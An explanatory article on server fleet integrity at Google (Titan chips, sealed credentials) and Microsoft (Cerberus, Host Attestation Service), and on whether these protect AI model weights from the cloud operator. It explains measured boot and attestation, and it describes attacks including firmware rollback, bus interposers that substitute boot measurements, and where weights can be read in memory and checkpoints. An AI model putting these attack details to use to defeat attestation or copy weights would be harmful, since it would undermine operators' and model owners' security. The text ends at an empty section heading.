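# Fleet integrity programs at the large cloud companies, and why they do not keep model weights from the operator

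## Roots of trust, measured boot and attestation

A fleet integrity program checks that every server a company runs has the intended hardware, firmware and software before the company gives it any work. The large cloud companies need one because they own more machines than anyone could inspect by hand, assemble them from many suppliers' parts, and often rent the same machine to one customer after another. Google's program relies on Titan, a security chip the company designed. Microsoft's program uses several parts, including a hardware design called Cerberus.

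The same data centres now hold the weights of large AI models. The weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces, and together with a fairly small amount of code they make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere without paying for the training and without the developer's restrictions. Whether fleet checks prevent this depends on who is copying the weights, so we need to distinguish four parties.

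The operator is the company that runs the machines, acting through whoever controls its signing keys and management systems. Operator staff are its employees or contractors, who may act against its rules. The model owner is the party whose weights are at risk; it may rent machines from the operator, or it may be the operator. An outsider is anyone else, such as a criminal group, a foreign intelligence service or another customer of the same cloud. An engineer who copies a customer's files against company policy counts as operator staff, and the company's own controls may stop the copying. If management orders the copying, or a government compels the company to do it, the operator itself is acting, and it runs the controls that would have to stop it.

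### Why attackers want the firmware

Firmware is software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US standards institute NIST, explains that manufacturers write it into nonvolatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. On most servers the main firmware follows a standard called UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface). This firmware runs as soon as the power comes on, prepares the processor and memory, and loads a small program called the bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Malicious code at the start of this sequence can alter everything that loads afterwards, and antivirus software inside the operating system starts too late to prevent it.

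Firmware malware is also hard to remove. *A Call to Action*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes malware that survives a reboot, malware that survives a fresh installation of the operating system, and malware on the motherboard that survives a new hard drive. CISA writes that a machine with the motherboard kind should basically be thrown away. Most incident responders consider a machine clean once they have reinstalled the operating system, so an attacker in the firmware can remain after the clean-up.

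Another weak point in servers is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that administrators use to control the machine remotely. SecurityWeek reported on a flaw in the controllers of the server maker Supermicro that let an attacker get malicious firmware past the signature check and gain lasting control of both the controller and the operating system. Supermicro issued a patch, but the security firm Binarly found a way around it, and then a similar flaw that also defeated the feature meant to guarantee the firmware's authenticity. Such flaws are not limited to Supermicro. NVIDIA's security researchers took apart a controller firmware package commonly used in data centres, without access to its source code, and found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits.

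### Measurement and the hash chain

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of code or configuration, taken before it runs. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length digest. Changing a single bit of the input gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same digest, so a digest identifies a firmware image.

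The digests need a home that the measured software cannot rewrite. On most servers this is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a set of registers called platform configuration registers, or PCRs. Software cannot write a chosen value into these registers. It can only *extend* one, which means that the TPM joins the old value to the new digest, hashes the pair and stores the result:

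PCR_new = H(PCR_old || H(component))

Here H is the hash function and || means "followed by". Take a boot with three stages, in which the register starts at zero:

PCR_1 = H(0 || H(firmware))
PCR_2 = H(PCR_1 || H(bootloader))
PCR_3 = H(PCR_2 || H(kernel))

Real digests are too long to follow by eye, but a toy rule with the same structure multiplies the old register value by 7, adds the component's digest and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the digests are 12 for the firmware, 47 for the bootloader and 85 for the kernel, and someone then alters the bootloader, changing its digest to 48.

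| Stage | Digest, intended boot | Register | Digest, altered boot | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Bootloader | 47 | 31 | 48 | 32 |
| Kernel | 85 | 02 | 85 | 09 |

The kernel is identical in both boots, but the final values differ because the register carries the earlier change forward. The final value also depends on the order of measurement. Measuring the bootloader before the firmware gives 72 for the same three intended components.

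The real function must be one-way because, under the toy rule, the attacker who altered the bootloader can get back to 02 by reporting a kernel digest of 78. With SHA-256, finding such a digest is infeasible. A malicious bootloader can still report a false digest for the kernel it loads, but the firmware has already recorded the bootloader's own digest, and no later extension cancels it. Each stage therefore has to measure the next one before handing over control, a start-up sequence known as measured boot.

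A single final value shows that something changed but not what, so the machine also keeps an event log of everything it measured. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes how a checker replays that log by running each entry through a simulated register and comparing the result with the real register. If the two match, the checker can trust the log as accurate and read the individual entries. If they don't, someone has edited the log or it is incomplete.

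Nothing measures the first stage, so the chain has to begin with a root of trust, a small chip or circuit that starts from its own code and keys and checks everything else. Google Cloud divides the job into starting the measurements, storing them, and signing them for others to read. An ordinary TPM only stores and signs. It can't read the firmware itself and depends on other code to send it digests. If an attacker replaces the first code that runs, that code can send the digest of the genuine firmware, and the final value will look right. Titan and Cerberus close much of this gap by checking the firmware from a separate chip.

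### Secure boot and measured boot

Many servers use both secure boot and measured boot, but the two do different jobs. Secure boot checks the signature or digest of each component against lists held in the firmware and refuses to load anything that fails. Measured boot records what ran, good or bad, without blocking anything, and leaves someone else to judge the record. MITRE's *TPM Boot Integrity* notes that the TPM takes no action on its own measurements.

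Microsoft's *Secure Boot* describes who controls which software the firmware will run. One database holds the signers and digests that the firmware accepts, and a second holds revoked digests, which override the first. Further keys authorise changes to both databases. The platform key is above these keys and belongs to the platform owner, which for Azure is Microsoft. Whoever holds its private half can replace the keys beneath it or turn secure boot off.

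A valid signature shows that an approved party signed the code at some time, but the code may still have known vulnerabilities. The BlackLotus malware took advantage of this. According to CISA, it could roll a boot file back to an older, vulnerable version and then exploit the flaw. Microsoft at first gave customers a manual procedure to block the rollback, with automatic revocation to follow. Measured boot helps detect the rollback because the old and new files have different digests even if both are validly signed, but somebody has to compare the digests.

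Firmware makers still make mistakes with secure boot. The CERT Coordination Center's notice *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash can be used to bypass Secure Boot* (September 2026) describes a maintenance tool left in several vendors' firmware. An attacker who controls the boot settings could use it to run unauthorised code before the operating system loads. Cisco confirmed that a variant affects its UCS servers.

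### Attestation, and who chooses the right answer

Attestation lets a remote party check a machine's measurements and identity using signed evidence that the machine sends. With a TPM, the remote party first sends a random number, called a nonce. The TPM signs the nonce together with the register values, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The remote party then confirms that the key belongs to a genuine TPM, usually through the manufacturer's certificate, and that the nonce is the one it sent, which rules out a replay of an earlier response.

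Engineers from several companies agreed on names for the participants in attestation through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines three main roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier checks the evidence and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to admit the machine to a network or give it a secret. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, also called golden values, which list the measurements and identities it accepts.

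Attestation messages can take two routes. In the passport model, the attester gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to any relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier. The models differ in who has to trust whom. Google Cloud notes that a relying party in the background-check model decides what evidence it wants and picks its own verifier, while in the passport model both sides must already agree on a verifier.

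A nonce proves that the TPM signed the values recently, but Birkholz and colleagues caution that the values themselves may be much older. Boot measurements date from the last boot, so a server that has run for three months can sign a fresh statement about what it loaded three months ago. Unless the designers have extended measurement to programs that start later, that statement will not include a tool that an administrator has launched since boot.

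The reference values against which a machine's measurements are checked may come from manufacturers, distributors or the owners of the devices (Birkholz, Fossati et al., 2024, *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*), and the choice can be quite casual. NICo, NVIDIA's software for provisioning servers in a data centre, uses "trust on first use", which assumes that a machine is clean at the outset and turns its first measurements into the golden values for later boots (NVIDIA, *Measured Boot Attestation*). An administrator can approve one machine's report, a whole hardware model or, permanently, every machine at the site. NVIDIA warns that this last setting enforces no particular values. A machine that fails the check gets no certificates for communicating with the management service and repeats its request once a minute for up to ten years.

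The sample log in that documentation, taken from a Dell server, records a boot with secure boot switched off and no protection against devices reading the server's memory directly. If an administrator adopted all of those measurements as golden values, a later boot in the same state would pass, and one with secure boot switched on would fail until someone approved a second set of values. The cryptography would work correctly in both cases, but a match shows only that the machine's measurements agree with the approved list.

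Somebody must approve new reference values whenever a firmware or software update, or a change in loading order, changes the digests. Birkholz and colleagues state that if an attacker can modify the reference values or the rules for applying them, the process loses its integrity. They also allow a single entity to hold several roles at once. In a fleet integrity program the operator normally owns the attester, runs the verifier, maintains the reference values and acts as the relying party. This arrangement suits the operator, which wants to find out whether a supplier, an intruder or a previous customer has tampered with its machines and has no reason to deceive itself.

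One use case from Birkholz and colleagues arranges the roles differently. A manufacturer sells devices that run its machine learning model and wants to keep the model's details from everyone, possibly including the customer who bought the device. The manufacturer stores the model encrypted and releases the key only after a protected environment in the device has passed attestation with the manufacturer's own service. The party with something to lose therefore judges evidence from hardware held by someone it may not trust. A model owner who doesn't want to rely on a cloud company's good conduct is in the manufacturer's position, but a fleet check doesn't let the owner judge the evidence or withhold the key.

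### Where the weights are readable

Training needs the weights unencrypted, because computing on encrypted numbers is far too slow for a large model. The weights sit in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, where the training program reads and updates them at every step. They also pass through host memory, the server's ordinary memory, when the program loads or saves a model, and some training set-ups keep part of the model there to save space on the accelerators. Software with enough privilege on the host can read that memory. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* includes debugging controls among the things the company measures, partly because a debugger gives wide access to memory. Production machines must boot with debugging off.

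Large models do not fit on one server, so the links between servers carry pieces of the weights or updates to them, depending on how the engineers divide the work. Someone who holds an old copy of the weights and records every later update could in principle compute the current ones. The training program also writes full copies of the weights, called checkpoints, to storage at intervals so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. A checkpoint of a trillion weights at two bytes each is 2 terabytes, which fits on a single disk. Operators commonly encrypt their storage, but the cluster has to decrypt a checkpoint to resume training from it, so somebody controls a key.

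A boot check identifies the software that started on the server. It doesn't directly cover any of these four places, but that software, and the people who can log in to it or change it, determine who can read the memory, watch the links and open the checkpoints. The operator wrote the list of approved software and runs the service that compares each machine with it, so when a server passes, the operator learns that it started software the operator had approved.

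## How Google ties a server's identity to the software it booted

In Google's data centres, a server needs a private key before other servers will exchange traffic with it. A security chip in the server decrypts that key only if the server has started the software that Google intended, so a server that starts anything else has no usable identity on the network. Other servers check only that it can use its key, and they have no measurements of its software to judge. Google Cloud describes this arrangement in a document on boot integrity last updated in May 2024, and describes the chip in a document dated January 2025. Both documents include a warning that Google's systems may have changed since.

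### Titan's place in the server

The chip is Titan, a low-power microcontroller that Google first designed in 2014. *Titan silicon root of trust for Google Cloud*, by Google engineers Johnson and Rizzo (2018), explains that Google built it because nothing on the market met its needs and it wanted a part that worked with any vendor's hardware and that its own people could audit in full. Titan has a 32-bit processor, 64 kilobytes of working memory, 512 kilobytes of flash and dedicated circuits for cryptography. Google fits the chips to servers, network equipment and other devices, where one may protect a main processor, a baseboard management controller or an accelerator.

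A server's boot firmware sits in a flash memory chip on the motherboard, and the processor reads it over a simple serial connection, the SPI bus. Google puts Titan on that connection, between the flash and the processor. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, the following happens when the power comes on:

1. Titan holds the processor in reset, so that it can't execute anything, and runs code from its own read-only memory.
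2. Titan tests its memory for tampering.
3. The read-only code checks the signature on Titan's firmware and mixes that firmware's identity into the keys that Titan will derive.
4. The read-only code loads the firmware.
5. Titan's firmware checks the signature on the server's boot firmware. The processor has no access to the flash until this check succeeds.
6. Titan releases the processor, which starts to boot.
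7. The boot firmware may load further images, and it can measure them and send the measurements to Titan.

Google calls the result first-instruction integrity, meaning that it can identify the code that ran on the server from the first instruction. An ordinary TPM can't offer this, but Titan can because it reads the boot firmware directly. For the kernel, Titan still depends on measurements that the boot firmware sends over the bus.

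Titan also guards the flash while the server is running. Johnson and Rizzo describe how it watches the bus for forbidden commands and turns them into harmless ones before they reach the flash. When software installs new boot firmware, Titan checks the signature and lets only authentic images through, so an intruder who has taken over the operating system can't write malicious firmware and wait for the next reboot. An old, vulnerable image would still have a valid signature, which is how BlackLotus got past secure boot. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, Titan can therefore revoke code that Google has withdrawn, which also stops engineers from accidentally reinstalling buggy firmware.

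Titan keeps two copies of its bootloader and two of its firmware. At each stage it picks the newer copy and tries the other if the signature fails, so an interrupted update doesn't disable the server. If both copies fail, it freezes. Nobody can update the read-only code that begins this process. McLellan (2018), who heard Johnson speak at the Hot Chips conference, writes in *Google's Titan* that this code has to be small and free of bugs.

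Titan can also sign the entries in an audit log and number them with a counter that only goes up, as Savagaonkar and Porter (2017) explain in *Titan in depth*. An insider with full control of the server then can't delete an entry without leaving a gap in the numbering, or alter one without invalidating a signature. They could still do something that the logging software doesn't record.

### An identity that begins in the factory

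Google registers each Titan chip during manufacture so that it can later tell a real Titan from software that imitates one. Finished chips enter a room with no people in it, where a machine connects each one to another Titan that Google calls a Scribe. The new chip generates a random secret with its own hardware and burns it into fuses, on-chip elements that can change state only once. Every key the chip later derives starts from this secret, which the Scribe never receives. The chip gives the Scribe a public key derived from the secret, the Scribe signs a record of the key, and Google stores the record in a registry. When a new server joins the production network, Google's systems look up its Titan's public key there.

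A stolen Scribe could in principle sign records for counterfeit chips, so Google keeps the Scribe's signing key in memory that is erased when the power goes off. After each start, the Scribe has to fetch an encrypted copy of the key from a Google service, and a quorum of people must have set up that copy beforehand.

In 2018, Johnson and Rizzo described a further protection for Titan's identity key. Titan computed the key by hashing partial secrets held in different kinds of circuit, such as fuses and flash, so an attacker would have to extract all of them. Dedicated hardware did the computation, and Titan's own processor could not read the key.

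A chip under test needs functions that would be dangerous in a data centre, so Titan has six states. A raw chip does nothing, which makes a stolen wafer useless. The test state allows only testing, and the development state enables production functions for laboratory work. In the production state, a chip has unique keys and no test functions. A chip returned for analysis regains its test functions but loses its production ones, and the last state disables a chip permanently. Google burns fuses to change a chip's state, so nobody can reverse the change, and a development chip can never become a production chip. Titan also has sensors for lasers, heat and abnormal voltage. According to McLellan's account, Johnson conceded that some of this was overkill in a building with armed guards, but Google wanted to learn how to do it.

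The factory key identifies the chip but not the firmware it is running, and flawed Titan firmware could sign false statements with a genuine key. The industry standard for addressing this is the Device Identifier Composition Engine, or DICE. A DICE device holds a secret that only its earliest code can use. That code measures the next layer of software and derives a key from both the secret and the measurement, so different software gets a different key. Titan predates the standard and uses a similar method that Google developed. The chip's unique key endorses each signature Titan produces, and the endorsement includes Titan's firmware version. An attacker who reinstalls old firmware can still get signatures from the chip, but their endorsements will include the old version number.

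### Sealing a credential to a boot policy

Besides the chip's factory key, a server needs a second key pair to exchange traffic inside Google. Google calls this pair the machine credential, and its internal certificate authority (CA) signs a certificate for the public key. Every machine holds the CA's public keys, and before two machines exchange traffic, each checks that the CA has certified the other.

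Google Cloud's *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017) describes how machines use such credentials from day to day. Each production machine has a long-lived master certificate, which the CA replaces every few months. The machine uses the matching private key to sign short-lived certificates for its own connections and replaces those every few hours. By 2017, only machines running verified software could use their master certificates, though custom security hardware enforced this rule only "in some cases". The 2024 account covers the production machines that have Titan.

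The server keeps its credential on disk in encrypted form, as a sealed credential. Sealing combines encryption with a policy that the server must satisfy before the root of trust will decrypt. In Google's case the policy names the software that the server must have booted, and sealing takes five steps:

1. Google's machine automation, which manages updates, starts an update on the server and passes the intended software versions to the credential infrastructure.
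2. The credential infrastructure asks the server's Titan for a sealing key with a policy attached. Titan will use the key only if the server boots the intended versions.
3. The credential infrastructure compares the policy on the returned key with the versions from the automation. If they match, it issues a certified machine credential.
4. The credential infrastructure encrypts the credential with the sealing key.
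5. The encrypted credential goes onto the server's disk, and Titan decrypts it on later boots.

The comparison in step 3 matters if an intruder already controls the server when the update begins. The intruder might answer the request with a key made in software, but that key would lack the endorsement of a genuine Titan. They might instead request a key from Titan with a policy that permits their malicious kernel. Titan could supply it, but the policy would not match the versions the automation had announced, so the credential infrastructure would not issue a credential. Both defences assume that Titan's signature covers the policy as well as the key.

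On the next boot, Titan takes the first measurement in a measured boot that runs up to the programs above the kernel. If every measurement conforms to the policy, the operating system receives the credential. Otherwise the server can't use the credential, and the scheduler gives the server no work until Google's management systems repair it.

Google owns both the automation that names the intended software and the infrastructure that issues the credentials. If the automation named a kernel with a built-in tool for copying memory, the same five steps would seal the credential to that kernel and the server would join the fleet normally. In step 4, Google's infrastructure has the credential's private key in readable form before encrypting it, so Google could keep a copy of the server's identity. An outsider or a technician acting alone couldn't do either of these things, provided that Google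 restricts who may change its automation and credential systems.

### Using the key as evidence

With a sealed credential, Titan does the verifier's comparison on the server itself, and outsiders see only whether the server can use its key. Google Cloud calls this implicit attestation, meaning that a machine's ability to use its sealed credential is evidence that it satisfied its boot policy.

This works well for a very large fleet. When two servers connect, they make the ordinary certificate check that a secure connection needs anyway, without querying a verifier. A machine that boots the wrong software lacks the key from that moment, so nobody has to notice it and exclude it. *Platform Integrity Attestation at Scale*, presented by Google engineers at the Open Source Firmware Conference in 2021, lists fleet size, growing machine complexity and the need for high availability as the constraints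 on the design of their attestation system.

In one respect, the machine credential is weaker evidence of a correct boot than a fresh report signed by the TPM. A TPM's signing key never leaves the chip, but the operating system receives the credential after a correct boot. An intruder who breaks into the running kernel and copies the credential's private key may be able to use it from another machine that has booted different software. Other servers would accept that machine until Google revoked the credential.

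A valid credential shows a peer only that the measurements satisfied the policy Google attached, without revealing the individual measurements. The peer has to trust the CA to have attached a sensible policy, as Google's own servers do. A customer who rents a machine takes no part in the exchange and receives no evidence from it. Google has a separate remote attestation scheme for machines with several roots of trust, because a single boot measurement can't cover all their processors and cards.

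### Moving from a vulnerable kernel to a patched one

Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in kernel A, and Google sends a patched kernel B to the fleet. Some servers will miss the update, and an attacker might put others back on A. Kernel A still has a valid signature, so a signature check alone would let these servers continue as before.

Google therefore issues every server a new credential, sealed to a policy that only kernel B satisfies, and revokes the old one. The outcome depends on which kernel a server boots:

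| Kernel booted | Old credential, sealed to A | New credential, sealed to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Titan will not decrypt it | Titan decrypts it, and it is valid | The server joins the fleet |
| A | Titan decrypts it, but Google has revoked it | Titan will not decrypt it | The server gets no jobs or user data |

Google needs to revoke the old credentials because a server on the vulnerable kernel A could otherwise keep using its own. It also needs to issue new ones so that patched servers don't lose access along with the vulnerable ones. A server that has lost access can regain it once its kernel matches the intended version.

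This system depends heavily on revocation. In the 2017 account, many certificates for production machines have no expiry date, because Google feared that servers with inaccurate clocks would reject valid certificates and cause outages. Google instead compiles a list of revoked certificates, compresses it to a few megabytes and pushes it to its machines. Each machine checks its local copy when it sets up a secure connection. If Google still works this way, other machines will keep accepting a server on kernel A until they receive the new list. Connections that are already open might last even longer, since Google keeps them open to reduce cryptographic work.

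Google also has reason not to revoke old credentials too early. McLellan puts the number of servers at companies like Google in the millions, and in a fleet of one million, a one per cent failure rate for the update would take 10,000 servers out of service at once. Google Cloud does not say how long a server may go without the update before its old credential stops working. Until then, servers with a known flaw still receive jobs and data.

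The same procedure covers flaws in the boot firmware, with a new policy that names the patched firmware. Flaws in Titan's own firmware are harder to deal with, because Titan enforces the policies.

### Keys that old Titan firmware cannot reach

If Titan's firmware has a severe flaw, an attacker might get it to decrypt a credential without checking the policy, so a stricter policy wouldn't help. Google therefore has the hardware withhold the decryption key from old firmware.

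Google signs each release of Titan's firmware along with its version number. When the chip starts, its bootloader checks the signature, reads the number and passes it to the key derivation hardware. The firmware can then obtain keys for its own version and every earlier one, but not for later versions. Titan encrypts everything it seals, including the machine credential, with one of these versioned keys.

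Google publishes this property but not the circuit that produces it. A hash chain is one simple way to get the same behaviour, and the one below is only an illustration. Suppose that the chip allows for ten versions and derives the key for version 10 from its own secret. It makes each lower key by hashing the one above:

K_9 = H(K_10)
K_8 = H(K_9)
K_7 = H(K_8)

and so on down to K_1. If the chip boots firmware version 7, the hardware hashes K_10 three times and hands over K_7. The firmware can compute K_6 by hashing K_7 once and K_5 by hashing it twice. To get K_8, it would have to find the input that hashes to K_7, which is infeasible with a good hash function.

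Because newer firmware can derive the older keys, a server can still read its secrets after an update. When Google moves a chip from version 7 to version 8, the server still has a credential on disk encrypted under K_7. Version 8 receives K_8, hashes it once to get K_7 and decrypts the credential. If the sealing key depended on the exact firmware image, as in the basic form of DICE, the server would lose access to its secrets with every update.

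Suppose that version 7 has the severe flaw. Google releases version 8 and issues new machine credentials under K_8. If an attacker reinstalls version 7, the chip will run it because Google signed it, but the chip can't derive K_8 or open the new credential. It can still open anything that Google sealed under K_7. Google therefore has to replace those secrets and revoke the old credentials. Encrypting the same secrets again under K_8 would not help if the attacker had kept the old encrypted copy.

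By January 2025 Google Cloud was describing the number as a security version number, which rises when a release fixes a vulnerability. The key that signs Titan's firmware is kept in an offline hardware module, and a quorum of people is needed to use it. A flaw in the bootloader's version check could undermine the scheme, as could a flaw in the read-only code beneath it, which Google can't patch.

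Google has tried to move these features into the public standards because Titan's proprietary interfaces are a problem when it wants to use off-the-shelf hardware. Chris Fenner and Jeff Andersen of Google gave this reason in a talk for the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that publishes the TPM specification. Google contributed to version 1.83 of the specification, which lets a TPM tie a key to the TPM's own firmware. With the strictest kind of key, even the same TPM can't use it while running any other firmware version, according to the group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices*. Google Cloud wrote in January 2025 that its latest Titan chips already had the new features.

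### The bus between the processor and Titan

Titan and the processor are separate chips, connected by a bus that runs across the motherboard. Google Cloud names this as a weakness in its 2024 account. Its threat model includes an attacker who attaches a device, called an interposer, to the bus to obtain the server's decrypted credential.

The simplest attack is to listen while the credential crosses the bus. Encrypting the traffic can stop that, but an active interposer can also drop messages and insert its own. Suppose an attacker boots a malicious kernel. The genuine boot firmware measures it and sends the digest to Titan, but the interposer discards the message and sends the digest of an approved kernel instead. Titan then records an approved boot and decrypts the credential, which the malicious kernel receives. An interposer can also act earlier, letting Titan check the genuine firmware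 while supplying different firmware to the processor.

Most public work on such attacks concerns ordinary TPMs, which have the same kind of connection. NCC Group's *TPM Genie interposer attacks against the Trusted Platform Module serial bus* includes a working tool that undermines measured boot, attestation and sealed storage. Jordan Hand, a Google engineer who works on Titan's firmware, said in his Open Source Firmware Conference talk, *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers*, that the equipment costs less than 30 dollars and that the attacks get easier as data centre servers become more modular.

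The attacker needs access to the hardware. Google Cloud lists rogue staff and contractors among its threats because they have a legitimate reason to open machines for repair. Many people also handle a server before it is delivered. If the attack succeeded, the attacker's kernel would have the identity of an approved server, and other machines would send it jobs and data. If the server was due to load model weights, the kernel could read them.

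Google has made some progress against interposer attacks since its 2024 account. In January 2025, Google Cloud wrote that newer Titan installations mitigate these attacks with roots of trust inside the processor's package, where an attacker can't reach the connection between the root of trust and the processor without opening the chip. Google Cloud names Caliptra, an open design for such a root of trust, as part of its approach, but does not say what share of its fleet has this protection.

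The most detailed public design is the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers*, a May 2026 draft for public comment. A root of trust inside the processor measures the early boot firmware and derives a key from the chip's secret and that measurement. The firmware uses this key to open an encrypted session with the TPM, so an interposer cannot alter a message undetected. If the firmware detects a missing message, it has the internal root of trust invalidate the key until the next reset. The TPM releases secrets only to a processor that can use the same key, which requires the same chip running the same early firmware.

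The draft also addresses subtler attacks. An interposer could send the true measurements to an emulated TPM and false ones to the real TPM. To expose this, the processor's certificate includes the identity of the TPM with which the processor has been communicating. An interposer could also pulse the TPM's reset line to clear its registers while the malicious kernel keeps running, then enter the approved measurements. The early firmware therefore writes a marker into the TPM that disappears on a reset, and only the early firmware's key can recreate it.

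The drawback of this protection is that a firmware update changes the processor's key, so secrets tied to the old key stop working. The draft does not offer a solution. Google already issues new credentials when it updates a server, so it may handle this more easily than most companies would.

The Trusted Computing Group tells readers not to design products from the draft. The draft does not address several attacks, including reading secrets directly from the processor's memory, opening the chip packages and exploiting unknown flaws in approved software. It also relies on a trustworthy remote verifier to decide whether a given processor and TPM belong together and whether the booted software is legitimate.

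## How Microsoft checks Azure servers before they join the fleet

Microsoft runs a verifier called the Host Attestation Service in every cluster of Azure, its cloud service. A server, or host, that fails its check can't communicate with the rest of the fleet. Beneath the service, a chip design called Cerberus protects the firmware that each host boots. Microsoft has since added records of where each server's security chips came from, and another chip that holds encryption keys.

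### Cerberus and the firmware manifest

Microsoft announced Cerberus in November 2017 and offered the design to the Open Compute Project, where companies share designs for data centre hardware. Like Titan, Cerberus is a microcontroller that sits on the SPI bus and intercepts the host's accesses to the firmware flash, before boot and while the server is running.

The first Cerberus draft covered the motherboard: the UEFI firmware, the baseboard management controller's firmware and the option ROMs, small programs that add-in cards supply for use during boot. Microsoft hoped to extend it to disks, network cards and GPUs. In its current documentation, Microsoft writes that Cerberus measurements can validate the host, the management controller and all peripherals. Each Cerberus chip has its own cryptographic identity, with a certificate chain that leads back to a Microsoft certificate authority.

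Cerberus checks firmware against a Platform Firmware Manifest, a list of authorised versions. If the manifest for one server model listed versions 14 and 15 of the boot firmware, a vulnerable version 12 would fail the check even though its signature is still valid. Microsoft can keep version 14 on the list while the fleet moves to version 15, then remove it.

NIST's firmware guidance, SP 800-193, recommends protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting any that happen, and recovering to a good copy. The online guide *Project Cerberus* describes three areas of flash that serve these purposes. New firmware goes into a staging area, where Cerberus verifies it before putting it into use. At power-on, Cerberus verifies the copy in the active area, and a recovery area holds another copy in case that one is bad. Microsoft called the design compliant with SP 800-193 in 2017, when the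 guidance was still a draft and the company was giving feedback on it.

The guide also compares Cerberus with Boot Guard, an Intel feature that starts its checks from code inside the processor. Boot Guard verifies only the host's main firmware, while Cerberus also covers the management controller's firmware. Boot Guard is better protected against attacks on the bus, because Cerberus is a separate chip and so has the same weakness that Google worries about in Titan.

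Microsoft lists four threats that Cerberus helps to defend firmware against:

- compromised firmware binaries
- hackers and malware that exploit bugs in the operating system, an application or the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines
- supply chain attacks during manufacture, assembly or transit
- malicious insiders with administrative privileges or access to the hardware

The last item, like the other three, covers only threats to the firmware. An administrator who tries to install an unlisted firmware version should fail. But if the same administrator uses a Microsoft-approved tool to read model weights out of memory, the firmware doesn't change, so Cerberus has nothing to detect.

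### The Host Attestation Service

Cerberus passes its platform measurement to the Host Attestation Service, which decides whether the host may join the fleet. Microsoft keeps the service in a locked-down part of each cluster, together with other services that control how hosts start up. The check works roughly as follows:

1. As the host boots, its software extends the TPM's registers with each measurement and adds an entry to the boot log.
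2. The host sends the service a compliance statement, which uses the log and the registers as proof of its configuration.
3. A certificate system checks where the request came from.
4. The service compares the statement with an attestation policy, which defines a secure state.
5. If the host passes, the certificate system issues its identity, and the service seals the credentials to that host and to specific register values.
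6. The host unseals the credentials and uses them to obtain further permissions in stages.

This is close to the passport model, since the host gets a result from the verifier and then uses it elsewhere. Like Google's sealed credentials, the result cannot be used on another machine or after a reboot into altered software.

Microsoft describes Azure's policy only in general terms but gives more detail about a separate product for companies that run their own servers. Microsoft's *Add host information for TPM-trusted attestation* describes how an administrator captures an identifier for each host's TPM, an allowlist of programs, and a baseline of boot measurements for each class of hardware. Azure's internal policy may differ, but in both cases the people who run the servers also decide what the servers must match.

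When a host fails the check, Azure blocks all communication to and from it and opens an incident. Staff must investigate the cause and look for signs of compromise before they can repair the host and check it again.

Such a strict procedure is disruptive if the policy is out of date. According to Microsoft's *Platform integrity and security overview*, thousands of hosts go through reboots, operating system refreshes or repairs every day, and Microsoft verifies each host before it joins the fleet. Suppose 5,000 hosts return on one day and one in a hundred fails because of a harmless change missing from the policy. Microsoft would have to investigate 50 hosts and keep them out of service in the meantime. It therefore has good reason to update the policy before it updates the hosts.

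### What the service measures

Microsoft gives the following as examples of the many measurements it takes.

| Measurement | What Microsoft requires | A change this would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot state | Secure Boot is on | Someone has switched it off |
| Databases of accepted and revoked software | Their digests are correct | Someone has added a signer or removed a revocation |
| Platform key and the keys that authorise database changes | They belong to trusted parties | Someone else can change the databases |
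| Debug state | All debugging is off when a production host boots | A debugger could read the host's memory |
| Code integrity policy | The policy is in force | Unapproved drivers could load after boot |

The second and third rows are needed because Secure Boot can be on and still accept the wrong software. An intruder could add their own signing key to the database of accepted signers, then install a bootloader signed with it. Secure Boot would load the bootloader because it has a valid signature from a listed signer. But adding the key changes the database's digest, so the Host Attestation Service can reject the host. The service can also use the digest of the revocation database to reject a host where an intruder has deleted an entry to bring back an old, vulnerable bootloader.

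The code integrity policy specifies which signatures are valid for drivers and other programs with access to the kernel. The host enforces the policy while running, and a violation sends an alert to Microsoft's security incident response team. Code integrity can therefore catch some changes that happen weeks after the last boot, which a boot measurement can't. It stops software that Microsoft hasn't approved, but a signed Microsoft diagnostic driver with broad access to memory would comply with the policy.

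### A server that arrives with debugging on

Manufacturers use debugging functions to test their boards. A factory could forget to turn them off on a server before shipping it to an Azure data centre.

The early checks would probably find nothing. Cerberus accepts the firmware because it is genuine and its version is on the manifest, and Secure Boot accepts the bootloader and kernel because their signatures are valid. The difference appears in the boot record, where the firmware has added an entry for the debug setting.

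The toy hash from the first section (old value times 7, plus the new digest, last two digits only) shows why deleting that entry wouldn't help. The intended boot ended with 02 in the register. If the firmware also records the debug setting, with a digest of 30, just before the kernel, the register goes from 31 to 47 and ends at 14.

If the host sends the full log, the service finds the debug entry and rejects the host. If tampered software on the host removes the entry, the service replays the shorter log and gets 02, while the TPM's register holds 14. The mismatch is also a reason to reject the host.

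Azure then blocks the server's communications, and staff investigate. They would want to know whether other servers from the same factory have the setting, and whether anyone used it to change the machine before it arrived. After the analysis, a technician can turn debugging off and restart the server. The restart produces a new log and new register values, and the host gets its credentials if these satisfy the policy.

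The check works because Microsoft decided in advance that production hosts must boot with debugging off. The "trust on first use" setting in NVIDIA's provisioning software would instead have recorded the debug entry from the server's first boot as part of the golden values.

The check also depends on the TPM receiving every measurement. If an interposer on the bus dropped the debug measurement and altered software removed the matching log entry, the log and the register would still agree.

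### Records of where the hardware came from

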